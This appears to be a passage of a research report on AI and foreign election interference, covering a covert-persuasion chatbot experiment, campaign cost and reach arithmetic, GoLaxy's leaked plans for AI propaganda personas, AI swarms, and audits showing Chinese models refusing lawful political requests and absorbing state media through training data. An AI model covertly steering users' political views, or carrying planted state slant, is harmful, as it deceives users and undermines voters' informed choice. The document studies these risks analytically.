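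The best evidence about ordinary use is a field experiment from November 2026. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states to use it for everyday questions. For one group, the chatbot secretly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. After eight weeks, the group's attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). Another group used a normal chatbot, also for eight weeks, then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

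The researchers also estimated the effect on a referendum on paying everyone $1,500 a month. The open conversation would change the result by 21 points. The eight weeks of hidden persuasion would change it by one point, but that estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

Part of the problem was that the chatbot had few chances to raise basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested questions to create more chances. Arguments made in passing also had little effect, an estimated 0.068 standard deviations among people who received one. Users in the group rated the chatbot as more biased than users of the normal version did, and they were less willing to keep using it.

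A chatbot would have even fewer chances to influence people's votes. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that in the last week of September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. A determined company could achieve more than this experiment did, because the researchers kept the chatbot subtle and changed only its instructions. Training the model to persuade would probably make it more effective, but arguing harder or more often would make the manipulation easier to detect.

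### How many people must take part

Suppose that a country has 10 million voters and one candidate is ahead of the other by 100,000 votes. Each person who switches takes a vote from the leader and gives one to the challenger, so just over 50,000 people must switch to reverse the result. The number of people who must have a persuasive conversation is

$$N = \frac{M}{2 \times e \times r}$$

where $M$ is the margin, $e$ is the share of participants whose vote the conversation changes, and $r$ is the share of those changes that last until election day. If a conversation changes 2% of votes and half of those changes last, about 5 million people must take part, which is half the electorate.

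| Margin | Votes changed by a conversation | Share that lasts | People who must take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2% | 50% | 5 million |
| 100,000 | 2% | 100% | 2.5 million |
| 100,000 | 7% | 33% | 2.2 million |
| 100,000 | 2% | 14% | 17.9 million, more than the whole electorate |
| 10,000 | 2% | 50% | 500,000 |
| 10,000 | 7% | 100% | 71,000 |

The 2% is close to the American result for Harris, and the 7% is close to the Canadian result for Poilievre. The 14% is the share of AI's effect on attitudes that remained after five to ten months. Every row is calculated as if people who tell a researcher they would switch actually do, which is generous. Persuading people to vote who would otherwise stay at home is less efficient than persuading people to switch, because each new voter changes the margin by one vote rather than two. The campaign would need just over 100,000 new voters.

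The closeness of the election matters at least as much as the quality of the chatbot, because a campaign needs to reach only a tenth as many people if the margin is a tenth of the size. A foreign state usually can't make an election close, but it can choose to interfere in close ones.

Getting people to talk to the chatbot is the hardest part. Chen and colleagues paid for advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people a dollar to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw them, 73 (less than 1%) wrote at least two messages. If all 10 million voters in the example saw such an advertisement and responded at the same rate, about 88,000 would talk to the chatbot. If the chatbot had a 2% effect and half of it lasted, fewer than 900 votes would change.

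Domestic campaigns can approach voters more directly. Wisconsin Public Radio reported that before the state's 2026 Supreme Court election, an AI chatbot texted undecided voters on behalf of groups supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. Taylor won, but the win alone is not evidence that the chatbot helped. A foreign state could try the same while posing as a local group, but it would risk exposure.

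The other side can also use AI. In the American experiment, the pro-Harris chatbot gained 2.1 points for its candidate and the pro-Trump chatbot gained 1.4. If both campaigns had used their chatbots on the same number of similar voters, Trump's gain would have cancelled two-thirds of Harris's, and the remaining 0.7 points could easily be chance. A campaign can't reply directly to a chatbot it doesn't know about, but its canvassing and advertising would still offset some of the effect.

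### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot, compared with $100 with conventional video advertising. They paid $2.39 to $3.68 for each conversation, depending on how they recruited people, and assumed that 5% of conversations produce a lasting vote. The 5% comes from a survey in which support for cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants was still about five points higher five weeks after the conversation. That survey measured attitudes towards one policy, so changing someone's vote for a candidate probably costs a good deal more.

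The comparison with advertising depends almost entirely on the assumption that advertisements keep only 1% of their survey effect in real life, while the chatbot's effect is not reduced at all. Chen and colleagues took the 1% from the lowest of 12 experts' estimates for advertisements; the median was 14%. Using the median would cut the cost of advertising from $100 to about $7 per persuaded voter, making it cheaper than the chatbot.

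A government could afford either method. At Chen and colleagues' prices, 50,000 votes would cost between $2.4 million and $3.7 million. If only 1% of conversations produced a lasting vote, as in the first row of the table, they would cost about $12 million to $18 million. The obstacle is finding enough people to talk to. Prolific, the survey website where conversations were cheapest, had about 110,000 active users in the United States, which would yield about 5,500 votes even on the optimistic assumption.

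In the advertising trials, running the AI cost only about five cents per conversation and nearly all the other spending went on finding participants, so a rival with cheaper AI would save almost nothing.

### Whether a better model persuades more

A lead in AI could still matter if the leading state's chatbot were much more persuasive. The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues make it possible to compare several ways of making a chatbot more persuasive.

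| Change | Gain in persuasion |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 points |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 points |
| Selecting the most persuasive replies, in open models | 2.3 points |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
| Tailoring arguments to the individual | 0.4 points |

Training a model with ten times the computing power adds an estimated 1.6 points to an average effect of 9.4, a gain of about one-sixth. If votes respond in the same proportion as attitudes, that would reduce the audience needed in the first example from 5 million people to about 4.3 million. Parrack thinks a leading American laboratory has 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart. By the same estimate, that advantage would add less than one point, even if all of it went into a larger model. Among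 finished commercial models, the researchers found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness.

What developers do after the initial training matters more, and a state that is behind can do much of it too. The researchers trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change the user's mind. At each turn, the chatbot produced at least 12 possible replies, and the second model used its predictions to pick one. This raised the effect of a small open model from about six points to nine, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The method depended on records of 56,283 conversations that showed how far each person's opinion had moved. Such records may be harder to get than a good model. Hackenburg and colleagues have withheld most of the transcripts from their contest with debaters, partly because others could use them to train persuasive AI.

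Personal targeting is the least impressive item in the table, although it features heavily in warnings about AI. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no evidence that tailored messages worked better than a single generic one, and no advantage for conversation. The 2025 experiments disagree about conversation, since another found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a written message from the same model.

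AI's advantage over human experts also comes mostly from writing longer replies more quickly. Every modern chatbot, including one several months behind the frontier, can write faster than any person. In the contest with debaters, the AI wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

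Some evidence does suggest that the leader in AI would have an advantage in persuasion. In a separate test by Velez and colleagues, one conversation about basic income with Claude Sonnet 5, an American model, moved attitudes by 0.82 standard deviations, against 0.56 for DeepSeek V3.2, an older Chinese model. The margins of error are wide, and the two models differ in much more than general ability. Effects in the contest with debaters were also larger than in the 2025 experiments, at 13.9 points compared with 10.6 for the facts-and-evidence strategy. But the debaters had chosen the issues they expected to argue most persuasively, which may explain the difference. Experiments on today's models also can't rule out that a future model might persuade by some means other than the number of claims it makes.

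A lead in adoption could matter more than a lead in quality, because a company whose chatbot people already use doesn't need to find an audience. Suppose 5 million of the 10 million voters in the example used a rival's chatbot, and it shifted their votes by one percentage point, the effect Velez and colleagues estimated for basic income. About 50,000 votes would change, roughly the number needed to change the result. Velez and colleagues expect a smaller effect in a prominent election, where people hold firmer views.

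## Foreign interference in real elections

Election interference can target the result or people's trust in it. A foreign leader's open endorsement of a candidate is different, because voters know who is endorsing and can discount it. Domestic campaigning can be just as dishonest as interference, but the people behind it are citizens with a right to compete for power. These distinctions are harder to draw when a foreign state secretly pays a local party, or when voters repost that state's propaganda without knowing where it came from.

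American officials often use "interference" more narrowly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* (2026) reserves the term for covert attempts to disrupt voting or counting, and calls other foreign meddling "influence". An official who reports no interference may therefore still have seen a lot of propaganda.

| Method | What the foreign state does | How AI could help | Main obstacle |
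|---|---|---|---|
| Covert persuasion | Spreads messages through fake accounts, sham news sites or paid influencers | Writes posts in any language and runs the accounts | Reaching real people before platforms remove the accounts |
| Money and organisation | Funds a party, pays activists or buys votes | Writes material for recruits | Finding local partners and moving money secretly |
| Hacking and leaking | Steals private files and publishes them at a damaging moment | Finds ways in, searches the files and forges extra ones | Getting the news media to report them |
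| Tampering | Alters voter rolls, disrupts voting or changes the count | Finds flaws in election software | Paper ballots and audits |

### The record before AI

In *When the Great Power Gets a Vote* (2016), Levin counted 117 attempts by the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia to help one side in another country's election between 1946 and 2000. They affected about one in nine of the 938 competitive national elections in that period. The count includes public threats and promises as well as secret campaign money and dirty tricks. About a third of the attempts were made openly.

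Levin estimated the effect by predicting the governing party's vote share from its previous result, economic growth and other factors, then measuring how far the actual result differed from the prediction when a great power intervened. The side that received help gained about 3.2 percentage points, with a margin of error from 0.8 to 5.6. He calculates that a swing of about three points from winner to loser would have reversed seven of the 14 American presidential elections since 1960.

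The main objection is that great powers don't intervene in elections at random. Levin argues that they avoid hopeless candidates, and that candidates who are sure of winning refuse their help. If an intelligence service can recognise a rising candidate before the election statistics show any change, that candidate would beat the prediction even if the help achieved nothing. The estimate could also understate the effect of foreign help, if candidates accept it mainly when their campaigns are going badly. Accounting for wars, crises and other factors barely changes the estimate, but none of them reflects what the intervening state privately knew.

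Interventions that nobody discovered are also missing from the data. In *Introducing PEIG 2.0*, Levin (2025) extended the dataset to 2014 and searched the earlier years again. The new version covers a 25.5% longer period and has 37.4% more cases. It shows no change in the effect of interventions after the Cold War.

The average is a poor guide to the effect of a covert Russian campaign. For Soviet and Russian interventions alone, the estimated effect is 3.3 points, but the margin of error runs from about −2.2 to 8.9, so the true effect could be zero. Open interventions worked better than covert ones, because a state that must stay hidden can do less. Help can also backfire. In a new democracy's first elections, it lowered the favoured side's result by 6.7 points on average, according to *Dragging Them over the Finish Line*, a chapter in Levin's later book.

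The Russian social media campaign of 2016 is the best-studied covert online operation, and researchers have found no effect on votes. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation close to the government, posed as Americans, mainly to help Donald Trump. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users during the campaign and collected the posts in their feeds. They estimate that about 32 million Americans could have seen at least one of the agency's posts, but 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure. Strong Republicans, most of whom would have voted for Trump anyway, received about nine times as many of these posts as Democrats and independents. In the last month of the campaign, the average user received four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national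 news media and 35 from politicians.

People who received more Russian posts did not move towards Trump. The estimated effect on his vote was −0.18 points, with a margin of error from −1.15 to 0.78. In 95% of the researchers' simulations, his gain was below 0.7 points. Hillary Clinton lost Wisconsin by 0.77 points, and she would have needed to win it and other states to become president. Any effect on the overall vote would have been smaller than the effect among Twitter users, because only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter. If a net 0.7% of Twitter users had switched from Clinton to Trump, the margin would have moved by 1.4 points among them but by only about 0.3 among all voters, assuming that Twitter users were as likely to vote as everyone else.

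Eady and colleagues stress that they measured a correlation and looked only at Twitter. Their result doesn't cover the emails that Russian hackers stole from the Democrats and leaked in the same campaign. The leaks may have mattered more, because American news organisations reported on them for weeks and reached people that fake accounts could not.

### Elections since 2024

Romania is the only country where a court has annulled a national election largely because of an online campaign. In November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who declared no campaign spending, unexpectedly won the first round of the presidential election with 23% of the vote. Romania's president then declassified intelligence documents about a network of about 25,000 TikTok accounts and a backer who had paid influencers $381,000. Two days before the second round, the Constitutional Court annulled the election,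 citing undeclared funding and the opaque use of digital technology and AI. It is unclear what AI contributed, because the documents were mostly about coordinated accounts and paid people, and nobody has shown how many votes the online campaigning changed. The documents compared the campaign with Russian methods but did not prove that Moscow ran it. Romania's prosecutor general blamed Russia directly in 2025. Reporters at the Romanian site Snoop found that a domestic party, the National Liberals, had paid for a TikTok campaign that ended up promoting Georgescu.

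The strongest evidence from Moldova concerns money. In October 2024, the pro-European side won a referendum on joining the European Union by about 10,500 votes. Moldovan police said that a network run by Ilan Shor, a fugitive businessman living in Moscow, had sent $39 million to more than 130,000 people. The result would have been different if about 5,250 more voters, equal to roughly 4% of the number of recipients, had switched from yes to no. It isn't known how many recipients voted as the network wanted, or how many of them would have done so without being paid.

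AI played a supporting role in Moldova's parliamentary election of September 2025. An undercover BBC reporter joined a Russian-funded network that paid people to post propaganda and taught them to write it with ChatGPT. The organisers warned recruits against using too much AI, because the posts had to look natural. The BBC linked the network to at least 90 TikTok accounts with more than 23 million views, in a country of about 2.4 million people. The governing pro-European party still won just over half the vote and a majority of seats.

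China has repeatedly tried to influence Taiwan's elections. Before the presidential vote of January 2024, accounts linked to a long-running Chinese network called Spamouflage accused the ruling party's candidate, Lai Ching-te, of corruption. The Strategist (2024) also reported AI-generated presenters, faked paternity tests and supposedly leaked documents. Lai won, but his party lost its majority in the legislature, and experts disagree about whether Beijing's efforts contributed. Graphika's *Agitate the Debate* describes accounts that had posed as Taiwanese users since May 2022 to spread political videos and memes, but Graphika did not attribute the accounts to anyone.

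China put both open and hidden pressure on Taiwan's local elections of November 28, 2026. It sent warplanes towards the island, and its state media attacked Puma Shen, the ruling party's candidate for mayor of Taipei, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan votes in local elections as China sends warplanes, lambastes Taipei candidate* (2026). Months earlier, NewsGuard (2026) had found a network of fake accounts, 251 of which posted during Chinese office hours. Shen lost in a city that the party last won in 1994, according to Wu's *Taiwan's opposition keeps control of Taipei in local elections* (2026). But the party raised its total from five to ten of the 22 cities and counties. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Taiwan’s Ruling Party Emerges Stronger From Local Elections* (2026) calls this the party's best local performance since 2014 and attributes the results of most races to local issues. Beijing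 clearly didn't get the result it wanted, though the party might have done even better without Chinese pressure.

US intelligence agencies sent Congress a classified assessment shortly before the midterm elections of November 2026. *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms* (Matishak, 2026) reports how Jim Himes and Mark Warner, the leading Democrats on the two congressional intelligence committees, described it. They said that Russia was trying to hurt their party and reduce confidence in the vote. Himes said that China, Iran and North Korea were also running influence campaigns, but that no country was trying to hack election systems. Both men belong to the party they describe as Russia's target, and the public can't read the assessment to check their account.

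Drozdiak (2026), in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, reported that America's adversaries had used ChatGPT and Claude to plan large propaganda campaigns, but it wasn't clear whether they were using these tools against the midterms. American investigators don't usually estimate how many votes such campaigns change, because too many other things affect how people vote. Instead, they study how common the campaigns are and how they work.

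Many influence operations that use AI reach almost nobody. In May 2024 OpenAI described five run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel that had used its models, and rated none above 2 on a six-level scale of how widely an operation spreads. In August 2024 it banned accounts belonging to an Iranian operation that had used ChatGPT to write articles and comments about the American presidential election. AI made the text cheaper to produce, but most of the social media posts that OpenAI found received few or no likes, shares or comments.

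### GoLaxy's plans and its known operations

The most detailed account of how a Chinese company would use AI for foreign interference comes from 399 pages of internal documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing firm that grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. A disgruntled employee appears to have leaked them, according to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025). The documents describe a "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro, that would follow political debate, identify influential people, write material for particular audiences and spread it through fake accounts. The company also keeps files on individual politicians. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026), citing an analysis by the Taiwanese research group Doublethink Lab, reports that GoLaxy's clients include a Chinese military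 unit responsible for psychological operations against Taiwan. GoLaxy denies running a bot network or working on elections.

| Plan or claim in the documents | Evidence of use |
|---|---|
| Hundreds of humanlike accounts posting automatically on several platforms | Doublethink Lab confidently linked four accounts to GoLaxy |
| At least 100 invented people who can converse in Mandarin, Taiwanese and English | GoLaxy had trouble creating fake people on platforms such as Facebook |
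| Propaganda that the system writes and targets in real time | GoLaxy suggested messages for Taiwan's 2024 election, but it is unclear whether GoPro wrote or spread any automatically |
| A dashboard for American elections | US officials saw no GoLaxy influence operation in the United States |

Brett Benson, one of the two Vanderbilt researchers who revealed the documents, said that cost, scale and human labour no longer limit propaganda (Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived* (2025)). Ohlberg (2026), in *Outsourcing Influence*, is more cautious. She finds that fully autonomous systems are still mostly in testing, that people operate most of the accounts and that GoLaxy complained of limited funds.

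The evidence fits Ohlberg's account better, at least for the period the documents cover. But most of the documents with dates are from 2020, 2022 and 2023, so they are a poor guide to what GoLaxy can do with the models of late 2026. Taipei Times (2025), citing a Japanese newspaper, reports that the documents also mention propaganda for Taiwan's elections in 2026 and 2028. Ohlberg expects AI to ease the long-standing shortage of Chinese propagandists who write foreign languages well.

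A better language model would help GoLaxy less with the difficulty of running fake accounts. Western platforms look for groups of accounts that behave alike, so GoLaxy gives each invented person a single device, a stable internet address and a consistent time zone. This makes the accounts harder to detect, but each new one needs more equipment and care.

### Swarms of AI personas

A more advanced version of GoLaxy's plan is a "swarm" of AI personas. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) defines a swarm as a group of AI agents with lasting identities and memories. The agents pursue a shared goal while varying what they say, adapt to people's reactions and need little human supervision. They can also work across several platforms. Older bots mostly repeated the same message on a schedule, which made them easy to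 spot.

A swarm could influence people without long conversations by making an opinion look popular. Hundreds of seemingly unconnected accounts could express the opinion in different communities, and many people adjust their views to what their peers seem to think. A swarm could also harass a journalist or candidate until they withdrew from public life. Schroeder and colleagues say these harms depend on how platforms, news organisations and politicians respond.

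Persuasive chatbots are limited by the difficulty of finding an audience. A swarm might reduce that difficulty because its personas would join discussions that people already follow. To match national news media in 2016, the Russian agency would have had to put about 25 times as many posts into people's feeds. AI can write that many cheaply. But by election day, 75–80% of the exposure came from ordinary accounts sharing the posts, so the agency depended on real people to pass them on. A swarm could share its own posts, but only the followers of its accounts would be sure to see them.

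Nobody has yet shown that an AI swarm changed an election. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which discusses Mali and Ethiopia, still called such swarms a plausible near-future development in October. Researchers may be failing to detect successful swarms, because swarms are designed to imitate unconnected people.

### Tampering with rolls and counts

Changing the vote count would do the most direct damage, but it is also the hardest method to get away with in the United States. *Election 2026* (2026), a live tracker from the newsletter America 2.0, reports that elections run in more than 10,000 separate jurisdictions, about 99% of voters leave a paper record and every state audits its results. Nobody has shown that a hacker altered a vote in any American election.

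An audit of paper ballots can detect hacked vote records without a full recount. Suppose a candidate is losing by two points, and a hacker reverses the result by switching just over 1% of the votes in the machine records. Officials draw 500 paper ballots at random and compare each one with its machine record. The chance that they miss every switched vote is about $0.99^{500}$, or 0.7%. One mismatch gives them a reason to check more ballots. The audit works only if the paper ballots are kept secure, and many states use less thorough audits.

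An AI model that is better at hacking could find more flaws in voting software, but it can't alter paper ballots in a locked room. Voter rolls and results websites are easier targets. Deleting names from the rolls could cause long queues and force people to cast provisional ballots, which officials count only after checking that the voter is eligible. If an attacker changed the figures on a results website for an hour, no votes would change, but many people might never believe the corrected figures.

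### What a lead in AI would add

Russia has interfered in more Western elections than China has, even though it has no AI lab near the frontier. It makes up for this with money, local allies and a willingness to take risks. Levin found that great powers rarely intervene without a local partner who knows the voters. AI could supply some of that knowledge. For example, GoLaxy monitored 634,448 items of online content in one week before Taiwan's 2024 election. But AI can't supply a party, a candidate or a network of people willing to hand out cash.

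States that interfere in elections can already use excellent AI. Russian, Chinese and Iranian operators have used American chatbots, and when a company bans them they can run an open-weight model on their own computers. OpenAI has described a Chinese operation with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts that used DeepSeek and Qwen this way. One user asked ChatGPT to help with a status report that mentioned 300 operators in a single province. An American lead in AI doesn't take these tools away, so most of the interference described here would happen whichever country was ahead.

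An AI lead would probably help China most where its systems compete directly with the platforms' systems. Platforms use AI to find fake accounts, and a weaker detector could take longer to catch better fake personas. With a three-month lead, China could build an audience before an election while the platforms were still catching up. Fully autonomous personas would also free those hundreds of staff to work on many more elections, including small ones that Beijing now ignores. These gains would matter most in close races in countries whose languages few Chinese propagandists write well. However, platforms have information that an attacker lacks, such as which accounts share devices and payment methods, and this information stays useful even if the attacker has the better model.

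### Losing trust in the result

Voters can lose faith in an election even if nobody changes a vote. That loss of faith is a separate harm, because a democracy depends on losers accepting defeat. The Council on Foreign Relations uses the term "perception hacking" for campaigns that question an election's legitimacy, including by spreading claims of interference that never happened. Himes told reporters that Russia was "throwing everything out there" before the 2026 midterms, including doubts about voting machines. Taiwan's government accuses Beijing of spreading distrust of its electoral system, which Beijing denies.

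Faking evidence of election fraud takes very little AI. In 2024 Russian propagandists circulated a staged video of an actor destroying fake ballots, presented as real ones from Pennsylvania. Better AI could produce thousands of such videos for individual towns, but one video that reaches the national news may do as much damage.

Warnings about interference can also make people doubt elections. Eady and colleagues note that a foreign campaign may succeed by provoking a domestic reaction, even if it changes no one's mind. Schroeder and colleagues think some operators may even welcome exposure, since it can confuse people as much as a successful deception. In a televised address in July 2026, President Trump warned that American elections were vulnerable to foreign attack and alleged that China had tried to influence the 2020 election. He gave no evidence that anyone had disrupted an election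 or miscounted ballots, and the Chinese actions he cited were legal acquisitions of voter rolls.

Romania risked losing public trust whether it annulled the vote or let it stand. Letting it stand might have rewarded a secret campaign, but annulling it cancelled millions of people's votes on evidence that they could not fully examine. The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, said in January 2025 that a court should not annul an election on the basis of classified intelligence alone. Moldova faced a similar problem in 2025, when it barred two pro-Russian parties over alleged illegal funding days before its election.

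Staying silent is also risky, because voters then learn about interference from rumours or from the losing candidate. The United States has become worse at giving credible warnings. The New York Times reported that the Trump administration had dismantled teams at the State Department, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency that used to warn the public. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, found that federal cooperation with states and companies had weakened before the midterms. Officials who issue warnings could limit the damage by reporting how many real people an operation reached, as well as how many fake accounts it used.

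## Control over the sources people get information from

Control over information sources gives a state lasting influence over what people read and are told, whether or not an election is near. A state that can influence the chatbots or video feeds people already use can reach them all year, whereas a campaign aimed at one vote has to find an audience and persuade it before polling day. The state can also withhold information. People may end up knowing less about a subject, or believing something false about it, without realising that a foreign government was involved.

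A rival could gain this influence through its own companies' chatbots, by publishing text that other countries' chatbots absorb, or through the software that picks what people see on social media.

### How Chinese rules shape a chatbot's answers

China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the country's image. A company whose chatbot could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithms with the internet regulator before releasing it, as Pan and Xu (2026) explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. The regulator can fine or shut down companies that break the rules.

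A company can comply by removing forbidden text from the training data, by rewarding the model during training for approved answers, or by adding a website filter that blocks answers as they appear. Changes to the data or the training alter the model's weights, so they affect everyone who downloads the model, while a filter affects only people who use the website.

*Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Central European research institute CEIAS, reports that to pass the approval test, a company must submit 2,000 test questions, and its model must refuse or give an approved answer at least 90% of the time. The model may wrongly refuse no more than 5% of harmless questions, but companies probably write those questions themselves. Companies therefore have good reason to censor more than the rules demand, because they could lose their licence to operate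 over a forbidden answer but risk very little by needlessly refusing a question about another country's politics.

### What audits have found

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, the Chinese model BaiChuan refused 60% of the time and DeepSeek 36%, while the American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. One Chinese model falsely described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6–10% for the American models.

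Training data could explain part of the difference, because decades of censorship have left gaps in the Chinese internet. But asking a model questions in English instead of Chinese changed its refusal rate much less than switching from a Chinese model to an American one. The difference between Chinese and American models also narrowed on less sensitive political questions. ChatGLM, a Chinese model released before the 2023 rules took effect, refused only 10% of the time. The rules are the most likely cause of the refusals, though this evidence doesn't prove it.

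*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled experiment. It asked models to help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only whether the city named was Chinese, foreign or invented. Chinese models refused much more often when the city was in China. They were also less likely to help organise people than to help someone express an opinion, even when the organisers supported the government. Similarly, Chinese social media censors have long tolerated some criticism while suppressing posts that could bring a crowd together.

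Liu and colleagues' comparison between countries is much weaker evidence. Chinese models seemed to single out political requests more than American models did, by 18.4 percentage points, but this difference could easily be due to chance, and it disappeared when the researchers left out two of the American models.

The slant also affects answers to questions that have nothing to do with China. In April 2026 CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 soon turned to China's commitment to peaceful development under the Communist Party. On politically sensitive topics, Kimi did this in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek V3.2 in about a quarter. Questions about food or geography usually got normal answers, except when they concerned Taiwan. When asked about Taiwan's national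 cuisine, Alibaba's Qwen first said that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China.

Across the ten most sensitive topics, the share of answers with substantial Chinese messaging rose from 24% in English to 59% in Mandarin. These figures may be unreliable because another AI model scored the answers, and CEIAS reached the Chinese models through an intermediary service whose providers may add their own instructions. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a smaller test in which three Chinese chatbots gave almost identical answers in English, French, Japanese and Mandarin, so asking in English does not reliably avoid the censorship.

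### Whether the slant is deepening

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the US government's main tester of Chinese models. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. Across 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, each American model went along with an average of between 1.4% and 3.6% of the party's talking points.

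Remler concludes from CAISI's results that each new generation of Chinese models aligns more closely with the party. The table's scores for the first two DeepSeek models come from Remler, those for the third from TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, and those for Kimi from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*.

| Model | Released | Score in Chinese | Score in English |
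|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 9.3% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | May 2025 | 25.7% | 15.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | 12% | 5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | about 26% | 7% |

The jump between the two versions of R1 supports Remler. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) cites separate data showing that R1-0528 was the most tightly controlled model DeepSeek had released by then. But DeepSeek's next model scored less than half as high in Chinese and less than a third as high in English. Kimi's result can't settle the question, because CAISI had added questions to its test and warns against comparing the new scores with the old ones. Chinese models vary a lot, but these figures, which all predate Kimi K3.1 Pro, don't show a steady trend.

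### What changes when someone else runs the model

Downloading a Chinese model stops the company that made it from seeing users' questions or altering the answers, but any slant in the weights remains. CAISI ran the models on its own computers, so its scores measure the slant that remains after a download.

In one case the downloaded model was more slanted than the company's own service. *Guided Intelligence*, a study by Colville, Yang and colleagues funded by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, put the same questions to two versions of Kimi K2 Thinking. The downloaded version, which had no internet access, followed the Chinese government's line on Xinjiang, Taiwan's democracy and religious freedom. The version on Kimi's international website searched the web and gave balanced answers to some questions, citing sources such as Human Rights Watch. On others it began to answer from foreign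 sources, then stopped and displayed a refusal. So a developer who connects the downloaded model to good sources may get better answers than either version gave.

Retraining helps, but developers often do too little of it. The Japanese company Abeja used government money to adapt Qwen2.5 for Japanese users. When Colville and colleagues asked Abeja's model about human rights in Xinjiang, it wrote in one answer that it was "inclined to support the official position of the Chinese government." NurAI, a Malaysian chatbot for Muslims that runs on a DeepSeek model, seemed to fall back on DeepSeek's training when the researchers wrote in Chinese or made a typing error in certain sensitive questions. The slant can also pass from one model to another through distillation, according to research on DeepSeek R1 cited in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026).

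Some developers have edited DeepSeek's weights so that it no longer refuses questions, but Colville and colleagues report that these versions still gave slanted answers. This makes sense because an engineer can recognise a refusal and suppress it, whereas a slanted account of Tibet looks like any other answer unless the engineer knows what is missing.

### State media inside other countries' chatbots

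A state can influence foreign chatbots without owning any, because developers train their models on text from the open web. For *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched a widely used collection of training text for articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents, about 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24%.

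To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers further trained Llama 2, an American open-weight model, on articles scripted by the Chinese state. After 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Other Chinese text had a similar but weaker effect. Llama 2's original training included little Chinese, so the same articles would probably change a modern model less.

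Commercial models show the pattern this experiment predicts. Waight and colleagues had nine people compare answers to the same questions about China without knowing which language each question had been asked in. The raters found the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, chatbots also described governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less press freedom. Other differences between languages might explain some of this. The researchers think the influence has so far been unintended, since Chinese officials wrote the articles for human readers, but they warn that states now have a reason to influence models deliberately.

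Blocking state websites would not solve the problem. Only 12% of the matching Chinese documents came from known government or news sites, so most of the text had already spread elsewhere.

News publishers who stop AI companies from copying their sites may be making things worse. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, found that in English training data, the share of state media pages from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The last part of the rise came mainly from independent public broadcasters withdrawing their pages. State media of every kind still made up only 0.2–0.6% of the English data. In smaller languages it matters far more, reaching 7.8% of the text in Belarusian and 17.8% in Uyghur. (These figures count every government's outlets, including American ones such as Radio Free Asia.)

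### The Pravda network

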